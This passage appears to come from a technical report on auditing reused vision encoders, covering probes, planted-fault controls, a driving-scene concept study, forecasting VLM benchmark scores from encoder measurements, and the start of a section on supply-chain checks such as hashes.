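The search for CLIP-blind pairs compared two image encoders. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) had already applied the same idea to CLIP's text encoder. Its system, MultiMon, compares every pair of sentences in a collection. It keeps the 150 pairs with the most similar CLIP vectors among those that a reference encoder clearly separates. A language model then describes the patterns in these pairs and writes new pairs to test each description.

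With GPT-4 as the language model, MultiMon found 14 patterns, including negation and the difference between "few" and "many". For 12 of the 14, at least half of the new pairs also had very similar vectors. Image generators made errors on 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20.5% for a baseline. Without the collected pairs, language models asked for likely failures named only two of the 14 patterns, so most of the discoveries came from the search. The results also depended on the collection. MultiMon found the problem with time only in photo captions, and the problem with numbers only in a collection of sentences written for logic exercises.

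However similar two vectors are, this method can't prove that they lack the difference. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, express this through the best accuracy that any later component could achieve on a pair with opposite answers:

best accuracy = ½ (1 + d)

Here d is the total variation distance between what the component receives for the two images. If the processing is deterministic, d is 0 when the two inputs are identical and 1 when they differ at all, so only an exact match guarantees failure.

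Cakiroglu and colleagues constructed pairs of different images that become identical when resized for the encoder. For example, if resizing replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, raising one by 40 and lowering the other by 40 leaves the resized image unchanged. Real resizing uses more complicated weights, but a pattern of such changes can still alter the correct answer while keeping the model's input bit-for-bit identical. The method worked for 17 of 20 resizing configurations, and the researchers proved that it could not work for the other three. These artificial patterns do not explain errors on ordinary photographs, but they give auditors examples in which the information needed for the correct answer is certainly absent from the encoder's input.

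#### Pairs that differ in one concept

In the earlier X-ray example, a probe could succeed by detecting a hospital's mark because the mark usually accompanied the disease. Using pairs of images that differ in only one concept prevents this. If each of 400 street scenes appears once with a pedestrian and once without, the weather, road and buildings are equally common in both classes, so a probe that relied on them would score 50%.

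Such pairs are hard to photograph, so researchers usually render them in a simulator or edit existing pictures. Editing can leave traces that a probe detects instead of the concept, and simulated scenes have simpler textures and less variety than real ones. An auditor should therefore repeat at least part of the test on ordinary photographs.

#### Attributing similarity to parts of the input

Most attribution methods score each part of a single input, but the similarity between two inputs depends on combinations of features from both. BiLRP, which Kauffmann and colleagues used to trace similarities to logos and labels, accounts for these combinations. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) introduces another such method, which works for any pair of differentiable encoders without changing them.

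For inputs a and b, their method starts from blank references r and s, such as a black image and an empty caption. It gradually changes each blank into the real input and records how strongly each input feature affects each entry of the vector on average. Calling these average sensitivities J for a and K for b, the contribution of feature i of a together with feature j of b is:

Aᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − rᵢ) · (Σₖ Jₖᵢ Kₖⱼ) · (bⱼ − sⱼ)

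If f is the similarity score, the contributions add up to:

f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, s) + f(r, s)

If these four scores are 0.30, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02, the contributions total 0.23, so they don't fully account for the similarity of 0.30. An auditor should check that the scores involving blanks are small before relying on the heat map.

Moeller and colleagues found that CLIP models match phrases to the corresponding image regions, but much better for some kinds of object than others. Their method also works on pairs of images, so auditors can use it to check why an encoder represents two X-rays or two vans as similar.

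Someone still has to interpret a heat map. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on planted artefacts and tested three types of explanation on them. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know which artefact to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artefact when it did not. The study did not test attribution to pairs of features, but users of those methods face the same difficulty of recognising an unexpected cause.

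#### Splitting vectors into candidate features

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It is a small network that rebuilds each vector x as a sum of learned directions dᵢ, using only a few of them at a time. A common version minimises:

‖x − Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The number zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. The auditor looks at the images that activate a feature most strongly and tries to work out what they have in common.

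A sparse autoencoder can reveal structure that individual entries of a vector do not show. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) scored features from DINOv2 on how well they captured broad categories. Of 491,520 autoencoder features, 479 scored above 0.99, compared with six of 491,520 random directions. None of DINOv2's 61,440 original entries scored that high, although about 60 would have at the autoencoder's rate.

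But the resulting list of features can be very incomplete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. They still accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the list is complete. In a separate test on CLIP, some trained features were clearer than those of a randomly initialised autoencoder, but many trained features were ambiguous in two of the four layers.

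### Whether the probe did the work itself

High probe accuracy can come from the probe rather than the encoder, because a flexible classifier with enough examples can learn much of a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with random labels. Their probes identified parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a text encoder. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of 45 labels at random and used the same label wherever the word appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

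| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe did almost as well on meaningless labels as on real ones, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer widened the gap between the two accuracies while barely lowering accuracy on the real labels.

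For a vision encoder, an auditor could give each van a random label and test the probe on new photographs of the same vans. Labeling each photograph at random would not work, because no probe could predict the labels of new photographs, so the control score would always be close to chance.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are best solved by pure memorisation, which makes them unlike real language tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the vectors came from an untrained model. The control score therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, and low selectivity may partly mean that an encoder makes individual words easy to recognise.

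High selectivity is not conclusive either, although the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a sign that the representation encodes the property. A probe that read only the hospital's mark would score 95% on the disease and about 50% on random labels, so its selectivity would be high even though it detected no sign of the disease itself.

#### Comparing with an untrained encoder

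An untrained encoder has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews studies showing that a probe can decode significant information even from random features. For example, a random network usually gives different vectors to bright and dark patches, which may be enough for a probe to detect a lit indicator on a van.

If a probe scores 85% on the trained encoder and 80% on the untrained one, training has added little. The developer can still use the information, since it is in the vectors either way. But the untrained encoder's score shows that the test was easy, so 85% is weak evidence that the trained encoder can recognise indicators in harder scenes.

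### Planting a fault to test the audit

A positive control is a fault that the auditor plants deliberately. If the audit misses it, the lack of other findings is not evidence that the encoder is sound. To check a test for open van doors, an auditor could replace the vectors of open vans with those of the same vans closed, and confirm that the vectors now fail the test. The exact matches by Cakiroglu and colleagues can also be used to check the audit. If a probe appears to tell such a pair apart, its answer must come from something other than the vectors, perhaps a mistake in the test software.

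In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) audited sequence models, which process text in order, for a fault that lets later words affect the vectors of earlier ones. This fault makes predicting the next word artificially easy. Their test takes two texts that differ only in the last token, compares their vectors at every earlier position, and finds the largest difference. Without the fault, that difference is exactly zero in every layer.

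The positive control consisted of eight types of leak, each planted at three depths, making 24 faults per model. In eight public models, the test found all 192 planted faults, located each in the right layer, and gave no false alarms. The usual check, inspecting the settings that control attention, found none of them.

Three versions of another model, Falcon-H1, also showed a difference of zero in every layer. Kim and colleagues would have reported them as clean without a positive control, but the test missed all 24 faults planted in them. They then found that the models, as loaded on their computer, gave identical outputs for different texts, even at the position where the texts differed, so the test would have shown zero whether or not the models had the fault.

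The researchers did not identify the cause, though the software had warned of missing components while loading. They withheld judgment on the three models. One version responded normally in a later test and again showed no leak, but their software could not plant faults in it, so they consider that result provisional.

The same problem could mislead someone auditing an image encoder. An encoder that output the same vector for every image would appear perfectly robust to watermarks, because adding one would never change the vector.

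An audit can pass its positive control and still miss faults that its test inputs don't trigger. Kim and colleagues ran their main tests on 48-token texts, but found genuine leaks in two other models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, when they used longer texts. These models process text in chunks of 256 and 128 tokens, and the fault appears only when a text spans more than one chunk. Correcting a few lines of code removed it from both. Some vision systems similarly divide large images into tiles, so an auditor who tested only small images could miss faults that arise between tiles.

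### A traffic-scene audit from start to finish

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) combines single-concept pairs with probes to test five VLMs small enough to run in a vehicle, one of them in two versions.

The researchers chose four concepts that matter in traffic: whether an object is present, how many there are, where it is, and which way it faces. Each concept had two tests. For presence, one used a pedestrian and the other a traffic barrel. The researchers used CARLA, a driving simulator, to render images that were identical except for the concept. They placed the object at distances from 5 to 50 metres and made 500 images for each answer at each distance, in various towns and weather conditions. Most of the test images came from a town that was not in the probes' training data.

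For each image, they saved the vectors from every layer of the encoder and the language model, and from the projector's output. They trained linear probes on averages of these vectors and also asked each VLM the question directly. The table gives results for two of the VLMs with the object 5 metres away, or 10 metres for the side of the road. The probes used the encoder's last layer and the language model's final token, from which it produces its answer.

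| Question | Ovis2.5: encoder probe | Ovis2.5: language-model probe | Ovis2.5: answer | InternVL3.5: encoder probe | InternVL3.5: language-model probe | InternVL3.5: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian? | 94.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 94.8% | 87.0% |
| How many barrels (0 to 4)? | 94.6% | 98.4% | 86.8% | 73.8% | 96.1% | 74.2% |
| Which of the truck's blinkers is on? | 57.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.9% | 99.9% | 50.0% |
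| Which side of the road is the pedestrian on? | 62.6% | 99.8% | 98.0% | 72.6% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 66.4% | 64.9% | 50.0% | 56.2% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | 86.2% | 84.0% | 49.0% | 70.1% | 79.0% | 50.0% |

Chance is 20% for the barrels and 50% for the other questions.

The blinker results show the effect of averaging again. Ovis2.5's encoder seemed to record almost nothing about which blinker was on, yet the VLM answered every question correctly. When the researchers averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, probes on the encoder did much better. They report this as chance-corrected accuracy:

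(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The corrected score reached about 0.85, which corresponds to 92% accuracy on a question with two possible answers. The encoder had preserved the blinker's position in the arrangement of its patch tokens.

InternVL3.5 failed at a later point. A probe could read the blinker almost perfectly from the language model's final token, but the VLM answered at chance. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure, and they call it a perceptual failure when a linear probe cannot read the concept at the end of the language model. A perceptual failure can begin in any component. In InternVL3.5, for example, the projector lost much of the information about orientation.

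#### What changed with distance

The encoders recorded a pedestrian's presence almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres and less well at 30 to 50. At 30 metres, the pedestrian occupied only about 49 × 92 pixels of a 1920 × 1080 image. Finer details were lost at shorter distances. At 20 metres and beyond, probes on the encoder could not reliably identify the active blinker or the bicycle's direction, even with the left and right parts kept separate.

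The researchers trained new probes for each distance, so a lack of training on small objects does not explain the decline. The language model recovered some of the loss. In Ovis2.5, the corrected score for a pedestrian at 50 metres rose by 32% between the language model's first and last layers, perhaps because the question indicated what to look for.

#### How far to trust the results

Probes on the encoders' earliest layers detected pedestrians no better than chance, so the probes were probably not doing the recognition themselves. To test whether the VLMs used the directions the probes had found, the researchers changed the language model's vectors along the direction for "no pedestrian" and asked for a description of the scene. In 94% to 100% of valid cases, depending on the VLM, the pedestrian disappeared from the description while the rest stayed accurate. This standard was lenient because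 a case counted as a success if any of several strengths of change worked.

On real photographs taken at about 5 metres, the probes trained on simulated scenes detected pedestrians with 82% to 98% accuracy and counted them with 62% to 90%. The count test used only 52 photographs, and the probes for blinkers and direction of movement were not tested on real photographs. Most questions had only 100 simulated test images, and the lower end of the 95% interval was typically about eight percentage points below the reported accuracy.

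### Choosing what to test

An auditor can choose concepts by listing the decisions the product will make and the visible differences that should change each one. For a system that helps a car brake, those differences might include a van door opening and a pedestrian stepping out from behind it. The intended use also determines the test conditions. A car at 50 km/h covers 5 metres in less than 0.4 seconds, so good results at that distance are weak evidence that the system could brake in time.

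Automated searches can add concepts the auditor would not have considered. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt directed MultiMon towards self-driving by keeping only relevant sentences, and it found five kinds of failure, including confusion about time and spatial relations.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Differences That Matter*, took a more open-ended approach by training a VLM to write questions and alter images so that a target VLM would disagree with a group of others. In 20,000 attempts, the trained VLM exposed a confirmed error 91.1% of the time, compared with 21.4% for the same system without this training. They reported that, in a separate manual check of 1,000 disagreements, 81.3% were real failures of the target, 11.5% were ambiguous, and 7.2% had questions that could not be answered from the image.

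This search tests whole VLMs, so it does not show whether the encoder caused an error. It also rewards only disagreements with the group, so it tends to miss mistakes that all the models make. If the models share an encoder, those mistakes could include the faults that matter most to an auditor.

No finite list of tests can rule out a gap that none of them covers. Suppose an encoder passes tests on 50 concepts, and no test includes cracked turbine blades. A second encoder could give the same vectors as the first for every test image, yet give identical vectors to intact blades and blades with a hairline crack. Both encoders would get the same results, so the audit could not distinguish them.

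Testing on randomly chosen images does not solve this problem for an encoder alone, because a vector is neither right nor wrong until someone names a concept it should record. By contrast, people can check a finished system's answers, even on matters nobody thought to list.

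## Whether an audit predicts how the finished system performs and fails

The last premise of the argument is that an audit's findings predict failures of the finished system. Most research on this kind of prediction concerns average benchmark scores, which the best recent method forecasts fairly well. There is far less evidence about predicting the particular failures that a developer audits an encoder to prevent.

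### Four forecasts

A developer choosing between two encoders, A and B, might want any of four forecasts.

| Forecast | Example |
|---|---|
| Ranking | The VLM built on A will have a better average score than the one built on B |
| Size | Its average will be 5 points higher |
| Concepts | It will often misjudge whether a van's door is open |
| Inputs | It will misjudge this photograph of a van |

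A method can rank encoders correctly but fail to predict how much the choice between them matters. For example, three encoders whose VLMs average 50, 49 and 30 have the same ranking as three whose VLMs average 50, 31 and 30, but the gap between the top two is 1 point in the first set and 19 in the second.

Averages can also hide large differences between concepts. The 210 VLMs that Yang and colleagues built in 2026 include two that use the same language model, Qwen2.5, and have almost identical averages over 11 benchmarks, 45.95 and 45.91. On TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs, the model with a PE-Core encoder scored 23.6%, and the model with a Pixio encoder, which learns by reconstructing images, scored 11.2%. The Pixio model scored enough higher on captions and on questions about which objects were present to make up the difference. Even a perfect forecast of the two averages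 would not have helped a developer choose between these encoders for a product that had to read number plates.

Even an accurate forecast about a concept may be little help in predicting which inputs the system will get wrong. If a VLM misjudges 20% of open doors, a warning on every photograph of an open door would be wrong four times out of five.

### Early forecasts of average scores

In 2024, Yang and colleagues, a different team, proposed a "Law of Vision Representation". It estimates a VLM's score from two measurements of its frozen encoder. Alignment, A, is the average log-probability that the language model assigns to the words of a correct caption when only the projector has had any training. Correspondence, C, is the share of marked points, such as the tip of a bird's wing, that the encoder's vectors match to the right place in another photograph. The estimate is a quadratic function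 of the two:

score ≈ w₀ + w₁A + w₂C + w₃A² + w₄AC + w₅C²

The researchers fitted the formula's weights to 15 encoders and encoder combinations, and it accounted for 94% of the variation in their VLM scores, averaged over four benchmarks. A formula with this many weights would account for about 36% of the variation among 15 random scores. The usual correction for this lowers the 94% to about 91%, which is still a very good fit. But because the weights were chosen using these same scores, the result doesn't show how well the formula would predict scores for new encoders or combinations.

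They also tested a real forecast by training VLMs for only four of the 15 options, fitting the formula to those four scores, and using it to rank all 15. The best option was among the top three 87.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for random choice, which is the chance that four random picks include the best option (4/15). A developer would still have to train the shortlisted options to find the winner, for up to seven training runs in all. Seven random picks would include the best option 47% of the time, so the formula still does much better. However, its rankings were much less accurate in the larger 2026 comparison described below.

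*MIEB*, the Massive Image Embedding Benchmark (Xiao, Chung and colleagues, 2025), compared 50 models on a much larger set of 130 tasks and found that none led in every category. One group of tasks, Visual STS, presents sentences as images and tests whether the similarity between two images' vectors agrees with people's ratings of how similar the sentences are in meaning.

Xiao and colleagues compared encoders' scores with another team's results for VLMs built on the same encoders. The encoders' Visual STS scores correlated at over 0.99 with the VLMs' scores on two tests of reading text, OCRBench and TextVQA. Across 16 benchmarks, the correlation was strongest for text and chart tasks and weakest for a test of 3D perception that requires little reading.

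A correlation this high can occur even if the audit cannot separate similar encoders. On Visual STS, the image-only encoder DINOv2 scored 13 and a caption-trained CLIP encoder scored 64.5. Suppose a comparison contains equal numbers of each type, and the gap between the group means is ten times the standard deviation within each group, on both the audit and the VLM test. The correlation would then be 25/26, or 0.96, even if the audit ordered the encoders within each group at random.

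An encoder that scores higher on some standard measures can perform worse in the finished system. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compared encoders of the same size. It froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only a small network connecting them. The encoders that were better at matching images to category names made worse front ends for a vision-language model (VLM).

### How RAVEL scores an encoder

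RAVEL, which Yang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, ranks encoders without training a VLM. It assumes that an encoder suits a language model if images with similar vectors have captions that the language model also represents as similar.

1. Take 1,000 images with captions. The encoder produces patch tokens for each image, and the language model produces one averaged vector for each caption.
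2. Rescale both sets of vectors so that a few directions with large variation do not dominate the similarities. This step, called whitening, divides each main direction of variation by √(λ + 0.0001), where λ is its variance. The small constant prevents nearly constant directions, which may be mostly noise, from becoming too important.
3. Compare every pair of images patch by patch. For each patch in one image, find the most similar patch in the other, and average these similarities. Repeat in the opposite direction and average the two results.
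4. For each image, list the 100 most similar images. For its caption, list the 100 most similar captions.
5. Count how many of the same items appear in both lists, divide by 100, and average over all the images.

In symbols, for n images and lists of length k:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |Vᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / k

Here Vᵢ is the list of image i's neighbours and Tᵢ is the list for its caption. If 35 of the items nearest to a photograph of a van are also among those nearest to its caption, that photograph contributes 0.35. Two random lists would share about 10 items, so a useless encoder would score about 0.10.

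The researchers tested the method on their 210 VLMs, which combine 70 encoders with three language models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion weights. The 11 benchmarks cover visual questions, reading, captioning and related skills. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the VLMs' average scores.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for image categories | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
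| Alignment and correspondence formula from 2024 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Trained linear link between encoder and language model | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Original neighbour-overlap method | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| RAVEL | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

#### What the correlations mean for a choice

A rank correlation ρ can be converted into the chance of picking the better of two randomly chosen encoders. If the predictions and VLM scores are normally distributed:

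r = 2 sin(πρ/6)

P(correct choice) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With Qwen3-1.7B, RAVEL's 0.82 means choosing the better of two encoders about 81% of the time. The linear probe's 0.48 means about 67%, and guessing would give 50%. These figures include many easy choices between a strong encoder and a weak one. A developer usually chooses among a few strong candidates, so the success rate in practice would probably be lower.

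Forecasting the size of a difference is harder. The averages of the 70 VLMs built with Qwen3 have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, and their ordinary (linear) correlation with RAVEL's scores is 0.816. A straight-line forecast would therefore have a typical error of:

6.4 × √(1 − 0.816²) ≈ 3.7 points

The ten best encoders are within six points of one another. If one encoder's forecast score were 3 points higher than another's, the lower-ranked encoder would turn out better about 28% of the time, assuming normally distributed, independent errors. RAVEL can therefore help produce a shortlist, but it can't reliably identify the best encoder on it. A developer would also need results from some trained VLMs to convert the overlap scores into benchmark points.

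The same team also developed CKA-X, which predicts benchmark scores directly by comparing a new encoder with reference encoders whose VLMs have already been trained and tested. Its rank correlations on new encoders ranged from 0.36 to 0.51 with eight references and from 0.69 to 0.85 with 64. Even with 64, it did no better than RAVEL, which requires no trained VLMs.

#### Why earlier methods weakened on a wider range of encoders

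Yang and colleagues found that earlier methods based on similarity did well on small groups of related encoders but much worse as they added other kinds. One reason is that a method can rank encoders correctly within each family and still misjudge how the families compare. The numbers below are invented.

| Encoder | Method's score | VLM average |
|---|---|---|
| Caption-trained 1 | 0.20 | 46 |
| Caption-trained 2 | 0.22 | 48 |
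| Caption-trained 3 | 0.24 | 50 |
| Image-only 1 | 0.30 | 36 |
| Image-only 2 | 0.32 | 38 |
| Image-only 3 | 0.34 | 40 |

Within each family the rank correlation is 1. Over all six encoders it is −0.54, because the method rates every image-only encoder too highly.

Families can differ in this way because training gives them different dominant directions, which affect similarities but may have little to do with usefulness to a language model. Whitening reduces this effect. Averaged over the three language models, whitening raised the rank correlation of neighbour overlap from 0.19 to 0.78. Comparing images patch by patch gave 0.85 with whitening and 0.55 without it.

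A method based on Gromov–Wasserstein distance is also weak because it can match any image to any caption when it compares the overall pattern of distances among images with the pattern among captions. When the researchers examined the matches, only 0.8% paired an image with its own caption. An encoder could therefore score well because the overall patterns are similar, even if it doesn't place the right images close together.

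#### Limits of the evidence

The reported correlations may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers compared versions of RAVEL on the same encoders they used to evaluate it. Varying its main settings changed the average rank correlation by at most 0.021, so tuning those settings is unlikely to explain much of the result. A test on encoders released later would be better evidence. Also, 39 of the 70 entries in the pool come from three caption-trained families, often as the same design at different resolutions, so the pool is less varied than its size suggests.

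All 210 VLMs used small language models and the same training recipe. Each image was resized to a single square, without the crops that Gemma 3 uses. A larger language model, more data or a different way of dividing images could change which encoder is best. Even the three small language models each had a different best encoder.

The same encoder can perform very differently depending on the rest of the system. A 512-pixel SigLIP 2 encoder averaged 54.5 with Qwen2.5 but only 39.2 with Qwen3, where it scored 12.1% on TextVQA. The 384-pixel version averaged 52.6 with Qwen3 and scored 45.2% on TextVQA. The 512-pixel encoder's low scores with Qwen3 may come from a training run that went wrong, which no test of the encoder alone could have predicted.

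### Forecasts about concepts

An audit for missing concepts has to predict more than the finished system's average performance, and there is little evidence that audits can do this. CLIP's scores on nine visual patterns were too few to establish a reliable correlation with the errors of vision-language models (VLMs). The encoders with the best direct readouts did not make the best VLMs, and encoders' social biases did not reliably predict those of VLMs.

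Audits have had more success predicting how well a finished system reads text. MIEB's results from April 2025 showed that DINOv2 represented printed sentences very poorly. Yang and colleagues later built VLMs with Qwen2.5, and those using the four sizes of DINOv2 scored between 9.9% and 10.8% on TextVQA, compared with 32.6% with CLIP. On questions about whether an object was present, the largest DINOv2 gave a score of 88.8, close to CLIP's 89.2, so its weakness on text was not a general one. An auditor could have predicted the gap on TextVQA from the encoder results alone, although earlier VLMs built on DINOv2 had already shown it.

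This case was easy to predict because the encoders differed greatly and the audit tested almost the same skill as the benchmark. DINOv2 also learned without captions, which gave a clear reason to expect the weakness. A forecast about open van doors would have none of these advantages if both encoders recorded the doors to some extent.

Some encoders come with a network that redraws the image from their output. A person can check the redrawn image directly, but it may be a misleading guide to how the finished system performs. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the VLM correctly named a book's author even though the name was unreadable in the redrawn cover. In another, the title "Banksy in New York" was clearly legible, but the VLM gave a wrong answer. Across the five encoders with such a network, redrawing quality did not consistently predict VLM scores. Five encoders are too few to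 estimate the relationship well, but the examples show that the redrawing network and the language model can use different information.

### Warnings while a system is running

Several methods predict failures on single inputs. Papers usually report their performance as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

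In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) predicted when CLIP would assign an image to the wrong category. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the encoder's vectors into candidate features, then trained a classifier on the 300 most active ones. The AUROC was 0.94 on a test with ten categories, 0.86 with 100 and 0.81 with 1,000. The test images included ordinary photographs, distorted ones and deliberate attacks, so the classifier may have scored well partly by detecting altered images.

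Failures of complete VLMs are also partly predictable. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a small separate network that predicts which questions a VLM will get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81. Such a network may help because a model's own confidence is often unreliable. *ViLU* (2025) notes that a standard confidence score for CLIP-type models is too high on many of their wrong predictions and works poorly when categories are closely related.

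Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, tested VLMs on questions about things, such as landmarks, that the models could recognise in a picture and had learned the relevant facts about. The VLMs answered correctly 84.7% of the time when the question named the subject, but 42.1% of the time when it referred only to the picture. Probes on the language model's internal vectors flagged unreliable answers from LLaVA with over 92% accuracy.

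The probes were much less useful on an unfamiliar dataset. Ashok and colleagues trained them on three datasets and used them on a fourth, OKVQA, to decide when LLaVA should answer. The system answered 66.6% of the questions, and 39.2% of those answers were wrong, so a user could not safely have trusted an answer just because the probe had approved it. The probes still did better than the model's own uncertainty, which allowed answers to 58.0% of the questions, with 42.1% of those answers wrong.

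Warnings are also less useful when failures are rare. Suppose 5% of a system's answers are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of them while also flagging 20% of the correct answers. These rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88. Among 1,000 answers, the detector would flag 40 wrong ones and 190 correct ones, so only 17% of its warnings would be justified.

#### Why these are not forecasts before reuse

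Run-time methods need the actual input and, in most cases, examples of the system's own past failures. A developer who has not yet built the system has neither. The failures that Ashok and colleagues studied occurred after the VLM had recognised the object, so a better encoder would probably not have prevented most of them. FailSAE needs only the encoder's vectors to issue a warning, but it was trained on CLIP's own image-classification errors, and a VLM built on CLIP may make different ones.

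Before reusing an encoder, a developer might be able to predict individual failures from those of earlier systems built on it. In the CoFailMed audit of medical images, systems that shared an encoder usually did badly on the same cases. A developer could therefore collect the images that an existing system fails on and expect a new system with the same encoder and a similar task to do badly on many of them. This prediction would be less reliable for a new task or a different training recipe. It also requires access to another system's failures, which companies may not share.

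### A failure signal that was mostly one word

A method can predict failures well without revealing much about why they happen. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model got 239 of 300 prompts right. A simple classifier trained on its internal vectors predicted the failures with an AUROC of 0.93.

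Most of the signal came from the phrase "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone handed over keys, and on only 19 of the other 255. A rule that predicted failure whenever the prompt contained "the keys" would therefore catch 42 of the 61 failures and wrongly flag three of the 239 successes. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUROC is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left unflagged:

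½ (42/61 + 236/239) = 0.84

Looking for that phrase therefore provides about four-fifths of the classifier's advantage over guessing. If another system's users never mentioned keys, the 0.93 figure would not apply to them.

The audit also found an internal feature that fired strongly on these prompts and that an automatic labelling tool had described as relating to cryptographic keys. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature, accuracy on the 45 prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, which does not support the explanation that GPT-2 failed because it confused two meanings of the word. In five runs with different random prompts, this feature was the strongest signal of failure only once.

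The failures were more consistent. In all five runs, GPT-2 small failed on between 75% and 93% of the prompts about keys. This makes "GPT-2 small will usually fail when the object is the keys" a good forecast about a concept, even though the explanation behind it did not hold up. However, Moghadasi and Ghaderi found this pattern by testing the finished model, so it does not show that an audit of a component could have produced the forecast.

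### A decisive test

To test the fifth premise directly, auditors would have to predict failures on particular concepts before anyone trained the downstream systems. RAVEL and MIEB instead compared encoder scores with VLM results afterwards, mostly at the level of whole benchmarks. A better test could have six steps.

1. Choose perhaps ten encoders from different families and 40 concepts that matter in real products, such as open doors, lit indicators and the direction a vehicle faces.
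2. Define failure in advance. For example, a VLM might fail on a concept if it gets fewer than 75% of image pairs right.
3. Audit each encoder and publish a dated prediction, pass or fail, for all 400 combinations of encoder and concept.
4. Have other teams, who have not seen the predictions, build several VLMs on each encoder with different language models and training data. At least one version should use a large language model, and one should divide images into crops.
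5. Test the VLMs on images that the auditors did not use.
6. Count the failures that the audit missed and the false alarms it raised.

The results should be compared with a forecast that ignores the encoders, because some concepts are hard for every VLM and an audit could look accurate just by predicting failure on those. Suppose 100 of the 400 combinations fail in one version of the VLMs, with the following hypothetical results.

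| Method | Combinations flagged | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of each encoder | 90 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Flag the same ten hard concepts for every encoder | 100 | 55 | 45 | 45 |

The audit catches 60% of the failures, while the simpler method catches 55% without testing any encoder. The audit's main advantage here is that it raises 15 fewer false alarms. The most informative cases would be concepts on which VLMs fail with some encoders and succeed with others, because only those can show whether an audit helps a developer choose an encoder.

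An encoder audit would probably miss many failures, since VLMs often give wrong answers about information that their internal vectors encode correctly. It could still be worthwhile if it required few resources and most of its warnings were right.

The test would also have to allow for chance. With 100 image pairs per concept, a measured score of 75% has a standard error of about 4 points, so a VLM that scores 73% has not clearly failed. The 400 predictions would not be independent, because related encoders tend to share faults. Ten encoders might also be too few to estimate the error rates precisely.

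Training dozens of VLMs is expensive, but researchers could run a cheaper test with existing ones. Yang and colleagues have released checkpoints from their experiments. Auditors could publish predictions about narrow concepts that nobody has yet tested on those VLMs, and another team could then run the tests. This would show whether the predictions hold for small language models trained with Yang and colleagues' recipe. Most of the cost would be in writing the questions and running the models.

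## What supply-chain assurance establishes about a model component

An audit result applies only to the encoder that the auditor tested. A developer who later builds on that encoder needs to know that the file is the same one, that the new system really uses it, and that the audit covered conditions like those the product will meet. Supply-chain assurance means checking and documenting the parts that go into a product. For an encoder, it involves four separate claims:

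1. Integrity: nobody has altered the file since the publisher released it.
2. Origin: the developer knows who made the encoder, and from what data and earlier models.
3. Loading: the running system uses the encoder's weights and prepares images for it correctly.
4. Fitness: the encoder is good enough for the new use.

Most of the tools companies have adopted so far support the claims about integrity and origin. They provide much less evidence about loading and fitness, which matter at least as much to the person using the product.

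### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the commonly used SHA-256. Changing a single weight in an encoder gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so a developer who has the right hash can detect any change to the file. But a hash posted next to the download gives little protection against an attacker, who could replace both.

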